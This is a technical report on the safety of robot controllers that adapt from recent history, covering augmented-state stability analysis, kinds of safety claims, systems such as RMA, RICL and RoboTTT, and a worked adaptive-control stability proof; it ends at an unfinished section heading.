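# Safety of controllers that adapt in context during physical deployment

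## What is a controller that adapts in context, and what would make it safe?

A controller is a program or circuit that measures a physical system many times a second and chooses what to do to it next, such as how hard to drive a motor or how far to turn a rudder. Engineers call the physical system the *plant*, even when it is an aircraft or a walking robot. The rule that turns measurements into actions is the *policy*. In many recent robots, the policy is a neural network, a large formula whose output depends on adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed once the robot is deployed.

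A controller that adapts in context also keeps its weights fixed, but its behavior changes with its *context*, a record of what the plant has recently done and which actions came before. The network receives this record along with the latest measurement. The same weights can produce a gentle push for one record and a hard push for another, so a robot that picks up a heavy load can change how it moves within seconds, without retraining. However, a safety test of the weights covers only the records that came up during the test.

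*How do Transformers Perform Low-Level Control In-Context?* (Smith, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) gives a small, clean example. In it, a controller must swing up and balance a pole hinged on a simulated cart by pushing the cart. The masses of the cart and pole and the pole's length vary, and the controller is never given them. Instead, it gets a recording of the cart-pole moving freely for up to 50 time steps of 25 milliseconds each. The controller is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, and it chooses each push from the recording and the current state. Each new state and action then replaces the oldest entry in the recording. The transformer balanced up to 86% of 100 cart-poles drawn at random from its training range. A conventional controller designed for the average cart-pole balanced 78%, so the gain within that range is modest. On lighter, shorter poles outside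 the range, the conventional controller balanced none, while the transformer, given a long enough recording, did even better than on its training range.

A transformer of this kind stores the record directly. A recurrent network instead keeps a running summary called the *hidden state*, a list of numbers that it recomputes at every step from the previous list and the newest input. This report calls both "memory".

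The policy's actions move the plant, and the plant's movement determines what the policy receives next. Together they form the *closed loop*, and safety is a property of the loop. A network trained to balance a pole on a cart can copy an expert's actions almost perfectly and still drop the pole, because each small error moves the plant to a state the expert never visited. Smith and colleagues trained one network on clean expert recordings and another on recordings with random knocks near the upright position. With 50 steps of context, the network trained on clean recordings balanced 5% of the cart-poles, while the one trained on recordings with knocks balanced 86%.

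### Three ways of changing behavior

Engineers built self-adjusting controllers long before they had large neural networks. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the idea to a 1957 definition of an adaptive system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. Autopilots were an early application, because aircraft flew under too wide a range of conditions for one constant setting. In this approach, called *adaptive control*, the designer names the unknown parameters in advance and writes an explicit rule for correcting them, so an engineer can inspect their values at any time. An early example, the MIT rule, changes a parameter θ at the rate −k·e·∇e, where e is the difference between the controlled system's actual and desired output, ∇e is the slope of e with respect to θ, and k sets the speed of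 adaptation.

*Conditioning on history* needs no such named parameter. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it with two update rules. The weights stay fixed, and each step adds one action and one observation to the history. Whatever the network has inferred about the plant is held in its internal activity, in a form that nobody specified. Recurrent networks adapted this way before transformers existed. *Adaptive classification of temporal signals in fixed-weights recurrent neural networks* (2007) cites work from 1996 onward in which recurrent networks with fixed weights solved adaptive control problems, and it proves that such networks can adaptively classify signals that depend on an unknown parameter.

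Finally, a robot can *update network weights during operation*. *RoboTTT* (2026) divides the network into slow weights, which only training changes, and fast weights, which an update rule rewrites at each time step. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026) reports that a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, periodically updated its policy network on board while carrying a 2 or 3 kg weight on its calf.

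These categories overlap. The controller in *Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2025) updates the weights in all its layers using a law derived from a stability proof, so it is both adaptive control and weight updating. In *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026), every weight stays frozen while gradient descent, the usual training procedure, fits a single "belief" vector that the policy takes as input. One could call that vector a parameter or a memory. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by classifying controllers by where they store recent experience, whether in a summary vector, in temporary weights, or as raw history in the context window. Huang and colleagues turn the same question into an experiment, in which one clears the hidden state, removes the supplied context, or restores the old weights, and sees which of these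 undoes the change in behavior.

### A plant with one unknown number

Nearly everything that can go right or wrong with adaptation already appears in a plant that a pocket calculator can simulate:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Here x is the distance from where the plant should be, u is the controller's action, w is a disturbance such as a gust of wind, and a is a constant that the controller does not know. If a is larger than 1, any deviation grows by itself.

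Were a known, the action u = −a·x would bring the plant back to zero in one step, apart from the disturbance. Since it is not, the controller solves the equation for a, ignoring w, and uses the last step it observed:

â(t) = (x(t) − u(t−1)) / x(t−1)

It then treats the estimate as exact and applies u(t) = −â(t)·x(t). For example, if a = 1.2, the initial state is x = 1, the first action is 0, and there are no disturbances, the next state is 1.2 × 1 + 0 = 1.2. The controller correctly computes â = (1.2 − 0)/1 = 1.2 and applies u = −1.2 × 1.2 = −1.44, which brings the state to 1.2 × 1.2 − 1.44 = 0.

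A simpler controller would apply u = −k·x with a fixed gain k. The plant then follows x(t+1) = (a − k)·x(t) + w(t), and deviations die out only if a − k is between −1 and 1. If a can be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, k = 1 is enough and adaptation is unnecessary. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (Ho, 2026) studies the same plant with a anywhere between −Δ and Δ. If Δ is at least 1, no single gain works for every possible a, so the controller has to use its history.

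Ho also points out that the controller can learn the value of a only when x is away from zero, which is exactly when the plant is at risk. The estimate above divides by zero at x = 0, and near zero it magnifies any disturbance, which is how this controller can fail. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe an early account of this tension, the theory of dual control from 1960, in which a good action must both probe the plant and treat it with caution.

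### One fixed system on a larger state

The central observation about such controllers is almost a matter of bookkeeping. Todorov (2025), in *Dynamical System Optimization*, starts from the fact that once someone has specified a policy, no decisions remain: plant and policy form a single system that runs by itself. Where the policy is a recurrent network, Todorov joins the physical state x and the network's activity h into one longer vector, the *augmented state* (x, h). In general form,

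x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t), h(t)), w(t))

h(t+1) = g(x(t), h(t))

where f is the physics, π the policy and g the rule that updates the memory. None of the three ever changes. The controller "changes its behavior" only for an observer who watches x and ignores h.

In the scalar example the memory is the pair x(t−1), u(t−1). Substituting the estimate into the plant gives

x(t+1) = a·x(t) − x(t)·(x(t) − u(t−1))/x(t−1) + w(t)

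and the estimate has vanished from view. What remains is an ordinary dynamical system, open in principle to every tool that mathematicians have for such systems. It is not a friendly one, though. The plant was linear and the loop is not, since it divides by a quantity that the controller is itself trying to drive to zero.

The other obstacle is the size of the augmented state. A cart-pole has four state variables, and a window of 50 past states and actions adds 250 more numbers. Some standard methods compute safe regions on a grid. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) notes that the computation these methods need grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten grid points per dimension, the cart-pole alone needs 10,000 cells, and the augmented state needs 10 to the power 254. Most of those combinations could never occur, but excluding them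 requires proving which ones are impossible.

Testing runs into the same difficulty. The scalar plant with a = 1.2 could also have reached x = 1.2 from x = 2, with no action, if a disturbance of −1.2 had lowered the state from 2.4. The memory would then hold the state 2 and the action 0, so the estimate would be 1.2/2 = 0.6, the action −0.72, and the next state 0.72. With the earlier memory, the next state was 0. Although the plant, position and formula are the same in both cases, a tester who had tried only one of the two memories would have learned little about how the controller behaves with the other.

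Zhao, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *DRAM*, attached a memory module to a pretrained robot policy and tested it on LIBERO-10, a benchmark of long manipulation tasks in simulation, with 300 runs per setting. The policy succeeded in 99.0% of runs when the memory lasted the whole episode. When they wiped the memory every 8, 32 or 128 frames, the same trained network succeeded in roughly 73–76%. The policy without a memory module succeeded in 96.0%, so adding the module made performance much worse when its memory was interrupted. Wiping is a crude intervention, though, and these results don't show how often ordinary operation would lead to a bad memory state.

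Simply running for a long time may be a more natural cause of failure. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) propose the *unexplored states hypothesis*: recurrent models fail on long inputs because their hidden state drifts into regions that training never reached. In one model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens (word pieces), the spread of the hidden state was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at position 2,048. After only 500 extra training steps that started from the final states of other sequences, some models handled sequences of 128,000 tokens. These were language models, and whether robots drift in the same way is an open question, but a robot that trained on one-minute episodes and then works an eight-hour shift also runs far beyond its training length.

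### Four kinds of safety claim

"Safe" covers at least four different mathematical statements, and a proof of one is often no help with another.

**Bounded or convergent behavior** means that the state never grows without limit, or that it returns to its target. The usual proof uses a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like quantity V that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If V never increases, a state that starts near the target stays near it, and if V strictly decreases, the state converges to the target. For the scalar plant under a fixed gain, V can be x². Without disturbances, each step multiplies V by (a − k)², which is below 1 exactly when a − k lies between −1 and 1. For a policy with memory, V generally has to depend on both x and h, and such a function is hard to find.

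A bound of this kind does not necessarily keep the system within the walls of the room. Some proofs limit only the total energy of the deviations, which, as Ho points out, allows one large deviation if the others are small. Ho instead computes the peak deviation. If the plant starts at zero and disturbances are no larger than 1, the best worst-case peak that any controller can guarantee is 1 + Δ. This is 4 when a may lie anywhere from −3 to 3, while a controller that knows a can guarantee a peak of 1. Some of the danger of learning during deployment is therefore unavoidable under any design.

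An **invariant set** is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. If the whole set lies within the safety limits, a plant that starts in the set will always respect them. Schoellig and colleagues stress that satisfying the limits now is not enough, since a car one meter from a wall at full speed hasn't hit it yet but can't stop in time. Suppose a − k = 0.5 in the scalar plant and disturbances stay within ±1. From any x between −2 and 2, the next state is at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 in size, so that interval is invariant. A single disturbance of 1.5 can push the state out of it. Invariance also doesn't guarantee that a controller is useful, since a robot that never leaves its charging dock satisfies it. When the policy has memory, the set must consist of pairs (x, h), because a safe range of positions alone is not enough to establish invariance.

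**Expected cost within a budget.** Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error, often assign a cost to unsafe events and require the average total cost per episode to stay within a budget. The cost might be one point for every time step above a speed limit. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) shows that an average can hide severe episodes. A policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other 10 has a mean of 10, which satisfies a budget of 25 even though one episode in ten incurs four times that amount. *SteinGate* (2026) also criticizes averages because many safe runs can offset rare catastrophes. The budget also doesn't restrict when the cost occurs, so a policy could incur all of it in the first seconds, before it has adapted.

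**A bounded probability of failure** is the claim that the loop fails with at most some small probability, given a stated distribution of plants and disturbances. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) identifies estimates of this probability as important for acceptance and certification, and distinguishes them from *falsification*, the search for a single disturbance that causes a failure. A failure probability does not measure how bad the failure is, and it no longer applies when the real plants differ from the assumed ones or when an adversary picks the disturbances. The cart-pole result can be read as a rough estimate of this kind. The failure rate was about 14% over 100 trials, with a standard error near 3.5 percentage points, for cart-poles drawn evenly from the training range. This estimate does not carry over to heavier carts with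 longer, heavier poles, where the same network's success rate fell when Smith and colleagues gave it the longest context.

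## How do today's robots adapt from their recent history?

A walking robot has no sensor for ground friction or motor wear, but a simulator has exact values for both. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) used this difference in *RMA* to train a four-legged robot that adjusts its gait within a fraction of a second. Their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, first trains a policy that receives such hidden physical properties as input, then trains a second network to infer them from the robot's recent history.

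### Inferring the physics of the body and the ground

Both phases of training take place in simulation. In the first, a policy learns to walk by trial and error while it receives 17 numbers that describe the current physics: the load and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction, and the local height of the terrain. An encoder network compresses these to eight numbers, which Kumar and colleagues call the *extrinsics*. Because the encoder and policy train together, the extrinsics come to encode the information the policy needs to choose its next action and can omit the rest.

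The 17 numbers aren't available on a real hillside, so the second phase trains an *adaptation module* to estimate the extrinsics from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. This is possible because the load and the ground affect how a joint's actual movement differs from the commanded one. The correct extrinsics are available in simulation, so training minimizes the squared error of the estimate. During data collection, the simulated robot walks using the module's own estimates, including the bad early ones, so the module also learns from stumbles, as the cart-pole network did from recordings with knocks.

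On the real robot, the policy outputs joint positions 100 times a second and the module updates its estimate about 10 times a second, so the policy uses each estimate for roughly ten actions.

The unstable plant x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t) shows what this kind of training does to an estimate. Suppose the hidden number is a itself, the training plants have a spread normally around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.1. With one past step to go on, the guess with the smallest average squared error is

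â = (1 + 4·x₀·y) / (1 + 4·x₀²), where y = x₁ − u₀

Dividing y by x₀, as the simple controller did, gives a poor estimate of a when x₀ is near zero. If a = 1.2, x₀ = 0.05, u₀ = 0 and a disturbance of 0.1 arrives, then y = 0.16 and division gives 3.2. The trained guess is 1.02, because an uninformative history leaves it near the training average. Staying near that average makes the guess worse on an unfamiliar plant. If a = 3, x₀ = 0.1 and there is no disturbance, division gives exactly 3, while the trained guess is 1.08. The next action then lets the deviation grow from 0.3 to 0.58. A real adaptation module is far more complicated, but it minimizes the same kind of error.

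Kumar and colleagues tested RMA in simulation with physics parameters that changed at random during each episode and ranged slightly more widely than in training. The robot succeeded in 73.5% of episodes, compared with 62.4% for a policy trained to cope with all conditions without adapting and 76.2% for one that received the true extrinsics. Better inference of the extrinsics could therefore have raised the success rate by less than three percentage points, and most of the remaining failures come from the walking policy itself.

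A variant that estimated the 17 physical quantities directly reached only 56.5%. Different combinations of load, friction and motor strength can produce the same movement, so it may be impossible to identify the actual combination from the history, and the policy may not need that information. However, the extrinsics have no units, so an engineer cannot check them against a weighed load, as they could with the named parameters of classical adaptive control.

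The hardware tests used a Unitree A1, a robot weighing about 12 kg. Each indoor task had only five trials, or two where a method failed so badly that more would have risked damage. The robot stepped down 15 cm in 80% of trials, crossed an oily sheet in 90% of runs, and descended stairs on a hiking trail in 70%. It also carried loads up to its own weight. With the adaptation module switched off and more than 8 kg on its back, the robot failed to move but rarely fell, which is usually the better way for a machine to fail near people.

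RMA's adaptation module learns to match a single frozen encoder, so someone must first decide which version from phase one to freeze. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues, 2026) removes that step by merging the phases. SPARC trains two policies at once. The expert policy receives the true parameters and improves through reinforcement learning. The adapter policy receives only history. It trains a history network to match the expert's current encoding, which changes as the expert improves, and regularly copies the expert's other layers. Grooten and colleagues think the changing target helps, because matching one frozen encoder can mean copying its quirks. The adapter also chooses the actions while the system collects experience, so training can correct its errors.

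The researchers tested SPARC only in simulation, mainly in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, and left physical robots to future work. They trained on the most typical 80% of about 500 cars and held out the most unusual 20%. On the long Nürburgring track, SPARC completed a lap with 89.0% of the held-out cars and RMA with 78.0%. A policy that received the raw history, with no expert to learn from, completed a lap with 86.7%, so SPARC's advantage over that policy is modest. On the other two tracks, SPARC and RMA were within about one percentage point of each other.

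A comparison policy that received each car's true parameters, even during the test, gave the most interesting result for safety. On a short rallycross track, it completed a lap with every familiar car but with only 85.3% of the unusual ones, whereas a policy that saw neither parameters nor history completed a lap with all of them. Knowing a car's exact parameters evidently does not help a policy that never learned what to do with such unusual values.

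### Inferring the camera and the arm

Robot arms increasingly run *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, found that most VLAs use only the current images, instruction and joint readings. Such a model has trouble recognizing that the camera has moved or that the arm overshoots every command, because one image is compatible with many camera positions and calibration errors.

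*In-Context World Modeling for Robotic Control* (2026) describes a way for a robot to adapt to a new camera viewpoint by moving. Before starting the task, the robot makes a short series of unrelated movements, and the record of them goes into the model's context. If a command to move left shifts the gripper toward the bottom of the image, for example, the camera is probably looking from the side. The model learns in training to act differently depending on the record, without explicitly calculating a camera position. In simulation and on real robots, the method outperformed standard VLAs from new camera viewpoints. However, it requires the robot to move when the effects of its commands are most uncertain, a tension identified in the theory of dual control in 1960.

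Lian, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Reflective VLA*, gather similar evidence during the task itself. Their model keeps the last seven records, each made up of what the robot observed, the ten-step action it carried out, and what it observed afterward. The reason for including the result follows from Bayes' rule. If z stands for the unknown camera position and calibration, then

P(z | history) ∝ P(z) × ∏ P(O′ | O, A, z)

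where O is the observation before an action A, O′ is the observation after it, and the product runs over the records. Only the last factor connects the actions to z, and it requires O′. The network does not compute this formula, but an experiment bears out the reasoning. Across three simulated tests with altered cameras or calibration, a model without history succeeded 73.1% of the time. Adding past observations gave 72.3%, adding past actions as well gave 73.8%, and adding the results gave 77.8%. A longer record is of little use here unless it shows what the actions did.

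On a real robot arm, with the camera in positions not used in training, the success rate for placing an object in a box rose from 32% to 76%. For a smaller bowl, it rose from 16% to 64%, with 25 trials per condition. The gains in simulation were smaller. When Lian and colleagues added a constant error between commanded and actual movement, success rose from 55.2% to 61.3%, so the model still failed in more than a third of runs.

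### Copying from the nearest demonstration

Robots can also learn new tasks from demonstrations in their context. In *RICL*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2025) let a user teach a robot a new task by recording about 20 demonstrations, with no retraining on that task. The underlying VLA could not use such examples at first, so they retrained it once on 400 demonstrations of 20 other tasks, arranged in the same format.

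At each planning step, an image encoder turns the view from the top camera into a list of numbers, and a search finds the four demonstration frames whose lists are closest. Their images, joint readings and actions enter the context next to the current observation. The network then predicts the next action as a sequence of tokens, and the system blends that prediction with the action stored in the closest frame:

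probabilities = e^(−10d) × (stored action) + (1 − e^(−10d)) × (network's prediction)

Here d is the distance between the current image and the closest stored one. At d = 0 the robot copies the stored action from the demonstration, and the network's output has no weight. At d = 0.07 the two have about equal weight, and at d = 0.3 the stored action has a weight of only 5%. The distance depends only on the top camera, so if a loose grip looks normal from above, the robot can still give a high weight to the stored action and carry on with the next movement.

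On a real Franka arm, across eight tasks with ten trials each, the number of fully successful trials rose from 2 to 25 out of 80. But the demonstrations did not limit the robot's behavior. In one task, all 20 demonstrations showed the gripper dipping into a plate's depressions to move it, but the robot closed its gripper and pushed the plate from the side. The push worked, but someone who had approved the demonstrations would not have approved that movement.

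Liu, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Retrieval Help?*, tested the search step in simulation, with 250 runs per method. Choosing examples by image gave 40% success, compared with 26% for choosing them at random, but the difference was not consistent across tasks. When the search was run on frames from expert demonstrations, 87% of the retrieved examples came from the right task. This fell to 52% on the states that the robot reached itself. A policy's errors change what its camera sees, and therefore which examples it gets next.

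An example from the wrong task is sometimes useful because the tasks are similar, such as picking up a can of soup and picking up a can of tomato sauce. But the search also confused putting a bowl in a cabinet's bottom drawer with putting it on top of the cabinet, two tasks that share a scene but have different goals. A retrieval test on recorded demonstrations would miss much of this, even if the score were good.

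### Windows, keyframes and recurrent memory

Tasks with several stages need a different kind of memory, because a half-built toy can look the same before and after a step. Kadam and Parsa describe several designs. MemER keeps a compact set of important frames, which supports tasks that require remembering several minutes of events. StreamVLN, a navigation model, combines a sliding window of recent images with a slower, pruned memory of the surroundings. VLingNav stores notes in language so that a robot does not search the same places again.

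More history can also make a policy worse. Kadam and Parsa note that policies trained on long histories can rely on cues that do not cause the correct action. For example, if the arm moved left in the last ten frames, "keep moving left" is usually a good prediction in the training data, even though the past movement is not the reason the arm should move left. In *RoboTTT*'s experiments, adding a single earlier frame to a VLA lowered its average score on a toy-car assembly from 57% to 39.5%, but raised its complete successes on a circuit-building task from 3 to 8 out of 20. Lian and colleagues vary the time between records during training so that their network cannot rely on extending its previous movements.

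### Memory stored in weights

RoboTTT, developed at NVIDIA with Stanford and the University of Texas at Austin, keeps its history in a small network inside the large one. The weights of the small network are the *fast weights*, W. At each step, the large network produces three lists of numbers: a key K, a value V and a query Q. The system adjusts the fast weights so that the small network f predicts V from K a little better, then puts Q through the updated network:

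W(t) = W(t−1) − η·∇‖f(K) − V‖²

output = f(Q), using W(t)

where η is the size of the adjustment and ∇ is the slope with respect to W. The output feeds into the choice of action. To see the memory at work, let f(K) = W·K with a single weight that starts at 0, and let η = 0.25. Showing it K = 1 and V = 2 three times moves W to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. If K = 1 then arrives with V = 0, W drops to 0.875, halfway between the old memory and the new evidence.

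During training, the same updates run within each example sequence. Ordinary training adjusts everything else, including the fast weights' starting values, so that the resulting actions are correct. The robot starts each new run from those starting values.

This can be called context or learning, depending on where one draws the boundary. Gradient descent changes weights during operation, which engineers usually call learning. But the rule for changing them is fixed, the changes disappear at the next reset, and the fast weights can serve as h in the augmented state (x, h), like any other memory. The robot's behavior would still change if the large network's weights were frozen, so a safety case has to cover the update rule and the fast weights it can produce.

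A misleading measurement can affect a controller with fast weights for longer than it affects RMA. In RMA, the measurement leaves the window after half a second, although the robot may already have stumbled because of it. With fast weights, its effect fades only as later updates overwrite it, and it can influence behavior until the end of the run.

RoboTTT was pretrained on sequences of up to about 8,000 time steps, or more than four minutes, and the compute needed to choose each action does not grow with the length of the history. The developers then trained it for each task on sequences of about 1,000 steps, or roughly half a minute. The longest test task averages five minutes, so the fast weights keep changing well beyond the sequence length used in task training. RoboTTT performed worse when the pretraining sequences were also short, which the developers attribute to updates continuing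 beyond the length seen in training. Their explanation resembles the unexplored states hypothesis for recurrent language models.

All the main results come from a real two-armed robot. Across three assembly tasks, RoboTTT fully completed 24 of 50 trials, compared with 6 for the same VLA without memory and 11 for a version with a conventional recurrent memory. After watching one video of a person building an unfamiliar circuit, RoboTTT built it in 6 of 10 trials, while the recurrent version built it in none.

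A robot can also learn to recover from its own mistakes. In one training method, a person takes over whenever the robot errs. The robot's failed actions go into its memory, but it learns to imitate only the person's corrections. Averaged over RoboTTT and the recurrent version, this method raised scores on the toy car task by 33%, compared with 13% for training on the corrections alone.

### What these tests measured

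Announcements of robots that adapt can suggest stronger evidence than the trials provide. NVIDIA highlights that RoboTTT completed a ten-stage, five-minute assembly that no comparison system finished, but it did so in only 2 of 10 trials. NVIDIA's headline figure for robustness is 83% recovery after a person removed a part, against 53% for the best system with little or no history. The version with recurrent memory recovered in 31 of 40 trials and RoboTTT in 33, so the result supports long memory in general much more than fast weights in particular. Sridhar and colleagues show pictures of their arm coping while a person moves the objects, but they give no success rate for these demonstrations, and the model had received extra training on the task.

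| System | What holds the history | Where tested | Result closest to a safety measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMA (Kumar and colleagues) | Last half second of states and actions | Simulation and hardware | Time until a fall; force of ground impacts |
| SPARC (Grooten and colleagues) | Recent observations and actions | Simulation | Share of unusual cars that finish a lap |
| Reflective VLA (Lian and colleagues) | Last seven actions and their results | Simulation and hardware | Success with a moved camera or faulty calibration |
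| RICL (Sridhar and colleagues) | Demonstrations, searched at each planning step | Hardware; later simulation | Success and progress through each task |
| *RoboTTT* | Fast weights | Hardware | Recovery after a person removes a part |

For the robot arms, the main measure is whether the task succeeded, which is a poor measure of harm. In the trials of RICL, the original VLA sometimes wandered without touching anything, while the adapted one carried a bagel most of the way to a toaster and dropped it. Both count as failures. The adapted robot came closer to success, but it also moved an object before it failed, and if that object had been a kettle, its failure would have been much worse than the original's.

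## When can an adaptive controller be proved stable?

Schoellig and colleagues compare families of learning-based controllers by what each can guarantee. For model-free reinforcement learning, the kind of training used for RMA's walking policy, they list the guarantees as "none intrinsic". Classical adaptive control can guarantee more because it assumes more about the plant. Its standard proof is short enough to follow in full, so it is easy to see where each assumption is used.

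### A proof for one unknown number

The method is *model reference adaptive control*. The designer writes down a *reference model*, a simulated system that behaves as the real one should, and the controller adjusts itself until the plant follows it. Take a plant that moves continuously in time,

ẋ = a·x + u

where ẋ is the rate of change of x, and a is constant but unknown. The reference model is

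ẋm = −am·xm + r

where r is a bounded command and am is a positive number that the designer picks. With no command, xm decays to zero, and a larger am makes it decay faster. The controller applies

u = −k̂·x + r

where k̂ is an adjustable gain. The plant then follows ẋ = (a − k̂)·x + r, which matches the reference model exactly if k̂ = a + am. The controller can't compute that value, because it doesn't know a.

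There are now two errors. The controller can measure the tracking error, e = x − xm, but not the gain error, k̃ = k̂ − (a + am). Subtracting the reference model from the plant gives

ė = −am·e − k̃·x

The first term shrinks e, while the second can push it either way. The proof follows both errors through one Lyapunov function:

V = e²/2 + k̃²/(2γ)

where γ is a positive constant that will turn out to set the speed of adaptation. Since a is constant, k̃ changes at the same rate as k̂, so

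V̇ = −am·e² − k̃·e·x + k̃·(dk̂/dt)/γ

The middle term could make V grow. However, the designer is free to choose how k̂ changes, and the choice

dk̂/dt = γ·e·x

turns the last term into +k̃·e·x, which cancels the middle one. Only V̇ = −am·e² remains, and it is never positive. The update rule uses only e and x, both of which the controller can measure.

V therefore never exceeds its starting value, which keeps both errors bounded. The reference state xm is bounded because r is, so x and u are bounded too.

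Proving that e converges to zero takes one more step, because V stops falling whenever e is zero, even if the gain is still wrong. Integrating V̇ shows that the total area under am·e² is at most V(0). A finite area would still allow e to spike forever if the spikes kept narrowing. But by *Barbalat's lemma*, a function with a finite total area and a bounded slope must tend to zero. Here ė is bounded, so each time e² rises to a given height, it stays near that height for some minimum time and adds some minimum area. That can happen only finitely often, so e tends to zero.

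The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) credits Butchart and Shackcloth with the first stable design based on a Lyapunov function, in 1966. The older MIT rule was not based on a Lyapunov function, and Annaswamy and Fradkov note that it could become unstable when the adjustment lagged too far behind the measured error. Full stability proofs for discrete-time controllers came at the end of the 1970s.

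### What happens before the error reaches zero

Suppose a = 1, am = 1 and γ = 1, so the right gain is 2. There is no command, the reference state stays at zero, and the controller starts with k̂ = 0 at x = 1. The two equations become ẋ = (1 − k̂)·x and dk̂/dt = x². Dividing one by the other and integrating shows that x and k̂ move along a circle:

x² + (k̂ − 1)² = 2

At first the gain k̂ is too low, so x grows, peaking at about 1.41 when k̂ passes 1. Then x falls to zero as k̂ approaches 2.41. The tracking error converges as guaranteed, but the gain settles at the wrong value because its update goes to zero with x.

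Starting with a smaller deviation hardly lowers the peak. From x = 0.01, x still reaches about 1, a hundred times the initial deviation, because the gain barely changes until x has grown large enough to drive it. If there is a wall at x = 0.5, the robot hits it even though the theorem holds.

Faster adaptation lowers the peak. With γ = 100 and a start at x = 1, x never exceeds 1.005, but the gain ends near 11. A high gain tolerates less delay. If measurements arrive τ seconds late, this plant with a fixed gain k is stable only when

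τ < arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²)

This allows a delay of 0.60 seconds at the correct gain of 2, but only 0.13 seconds at a gain of 11. A delay of 0.2 seconds would therefore be harmless at the correct gain but would destabilize the loop after fast adaptation has raised the gain to 11. The growing oscillations would then raise the gain further, because the update, γ·x², is never negative. Annaswamy and Fradkov rank time delays among the hardest problems for adaptive control. Later designs tolerate some delay, many by confining the adjustable parameters to a bounded set.

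### When the gain reaches its right value

With a steady command r = 1, the same controller finds the right gain. The plant settles at x = 1, where the error can stay at zero only if k̃·x is zero, so k̃ must converge to zero. To find the right gain, the controller therefore needs recorded signals that carry information about the unknown parameter.

*Persistent excitation* makes this precise. Collect the signals that multiply the unknown parameters into a list φ. The list is persistently exciting if there is a window length T and a positive number α such that, for every starting time t,

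∫ φ·φᵀ dτ ≥ α·I, integrated from t to t + T

The condition requires every window to contain at least α of signal energy in every direction. When x is the only signal, the area under x² must be at least α in each window. In the first example x faded to zero, so no positive α satisfies the condition.

Learning two unknown parameters requires a richer command signal than learning one. Let the plant be ẋ = a·x + b·u with a = b = 1, and let the controller adjust both gains in u = −k̂·x + l̂·r. The correct gains are k̂ = 2 and l̂ = 1, but under a constant command r = 1, the plant can rest at x = 1 with any gains that satisfy k̂ − l̂ = 1. For example, k̂ = 0.9 and l̂ = −0.1 give ẋ = 0.1·x − 0.1·r, so any small disturbance grows. The controller can therefore track perfectly and still be unstable. A varying command would distinguish these gains from the correct ones, because x and r would no longer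 be equal.

Even with excitation, learning can be very slow. Jenkins, Annaswamy and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence Properties of Adaptive Systems and the Definition of Exponential Stability*, give an explicit rate for a simple estimation problem. If the signal never exceeds m, each window multiplies the squared parameter error by at most

1 − 2α² / (m²·T·(1 + m²·T)²)

For m = T = 1, an excitation of α = 1 guarantees that the squared error at least halves in every window, while α = 0.1 guarantees a reduction of only half a percent. Convergence is harder to guarantee in model reference control because the signals inside the loop depend on the controller's initial error. Jenkins and colleagues prove that in some regions far from the target, the errors shrink arbitrarily slowly however rich the command is. A rich command therefore does not guarantee that the loop stays bounded under disturbances.

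Some later methods, including several cited in *Bridging Model Reference Adaptive Control and Data Informativity* (2025), store informative measurements and keep fitting them, so they need excitation only for a limited period. A policy with a short context window instead drops old measurements, even informative ones. If a robot stands still for longer than its window, the window no longer contains any record of how slippery the floor was.

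### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that the designer knows the form of the plant's equation and that some gain makes the plant match the reference model. If the motor takes 50 milliseconds to build up force, the equation for ė is wrong and the cancellation fails. Every real machine has such *unmodeled dynamics*, which Rohrs's counterexample made notorious in the 1980s.

The designer must also know the sign of the input's effect. When the plant is ẋ = a·x + b·u and b is negative, the update above moves the gain the wrong way, and the unwanted term in V̇ doubles instead of vanishing. A designer who knows that b is negative can fix this by reversing the update. Annaswamy and Fradkov credit Nussbaum with removing the requirement in 1983, though some extensions of this kind use gains so high that they lose robustness. A scheme that Tian, Hou and Yan published in 2026 for plants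 with an unmeasured input gain still relies on knowing the sign.

The proof also assumes that u can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the motor in the example can deliver at most 1 in either direction. Once x exceeds 1, ẋ = x + u is positive for every input the motor can deliver, so no adaptation can bring x back down. For plants that are unstable without control, proofs that account for input limits hold only from a restricted set of starting states.

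Finally, a has to stay constant. If it drifts, V̇ gains an extra term, −k̃·ȧ/γ. Suppose the gain error never exceeds K and a never changes faster than δ per second. Integrating V̇ then bounds the long-run average of e² by K·δ/(am·γ). With K = 4, δ = 0.01 and am = γ = 1, the bound is 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.2. The controller can therefore tolerate slow wear, but a sudden change, such as picking up a load, makes V jump and starts a new transient.

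Since the 1980s, theorists have extended the proof to plants whose state is only partly measured. A recursive design method called *backstepping* has also extended it to many nonlinear plants. Most versions still require the unknown parameters to appear linearly in the equations, and the weights inside a deep network do not.

### Acting on an estimate, and acting to improve it

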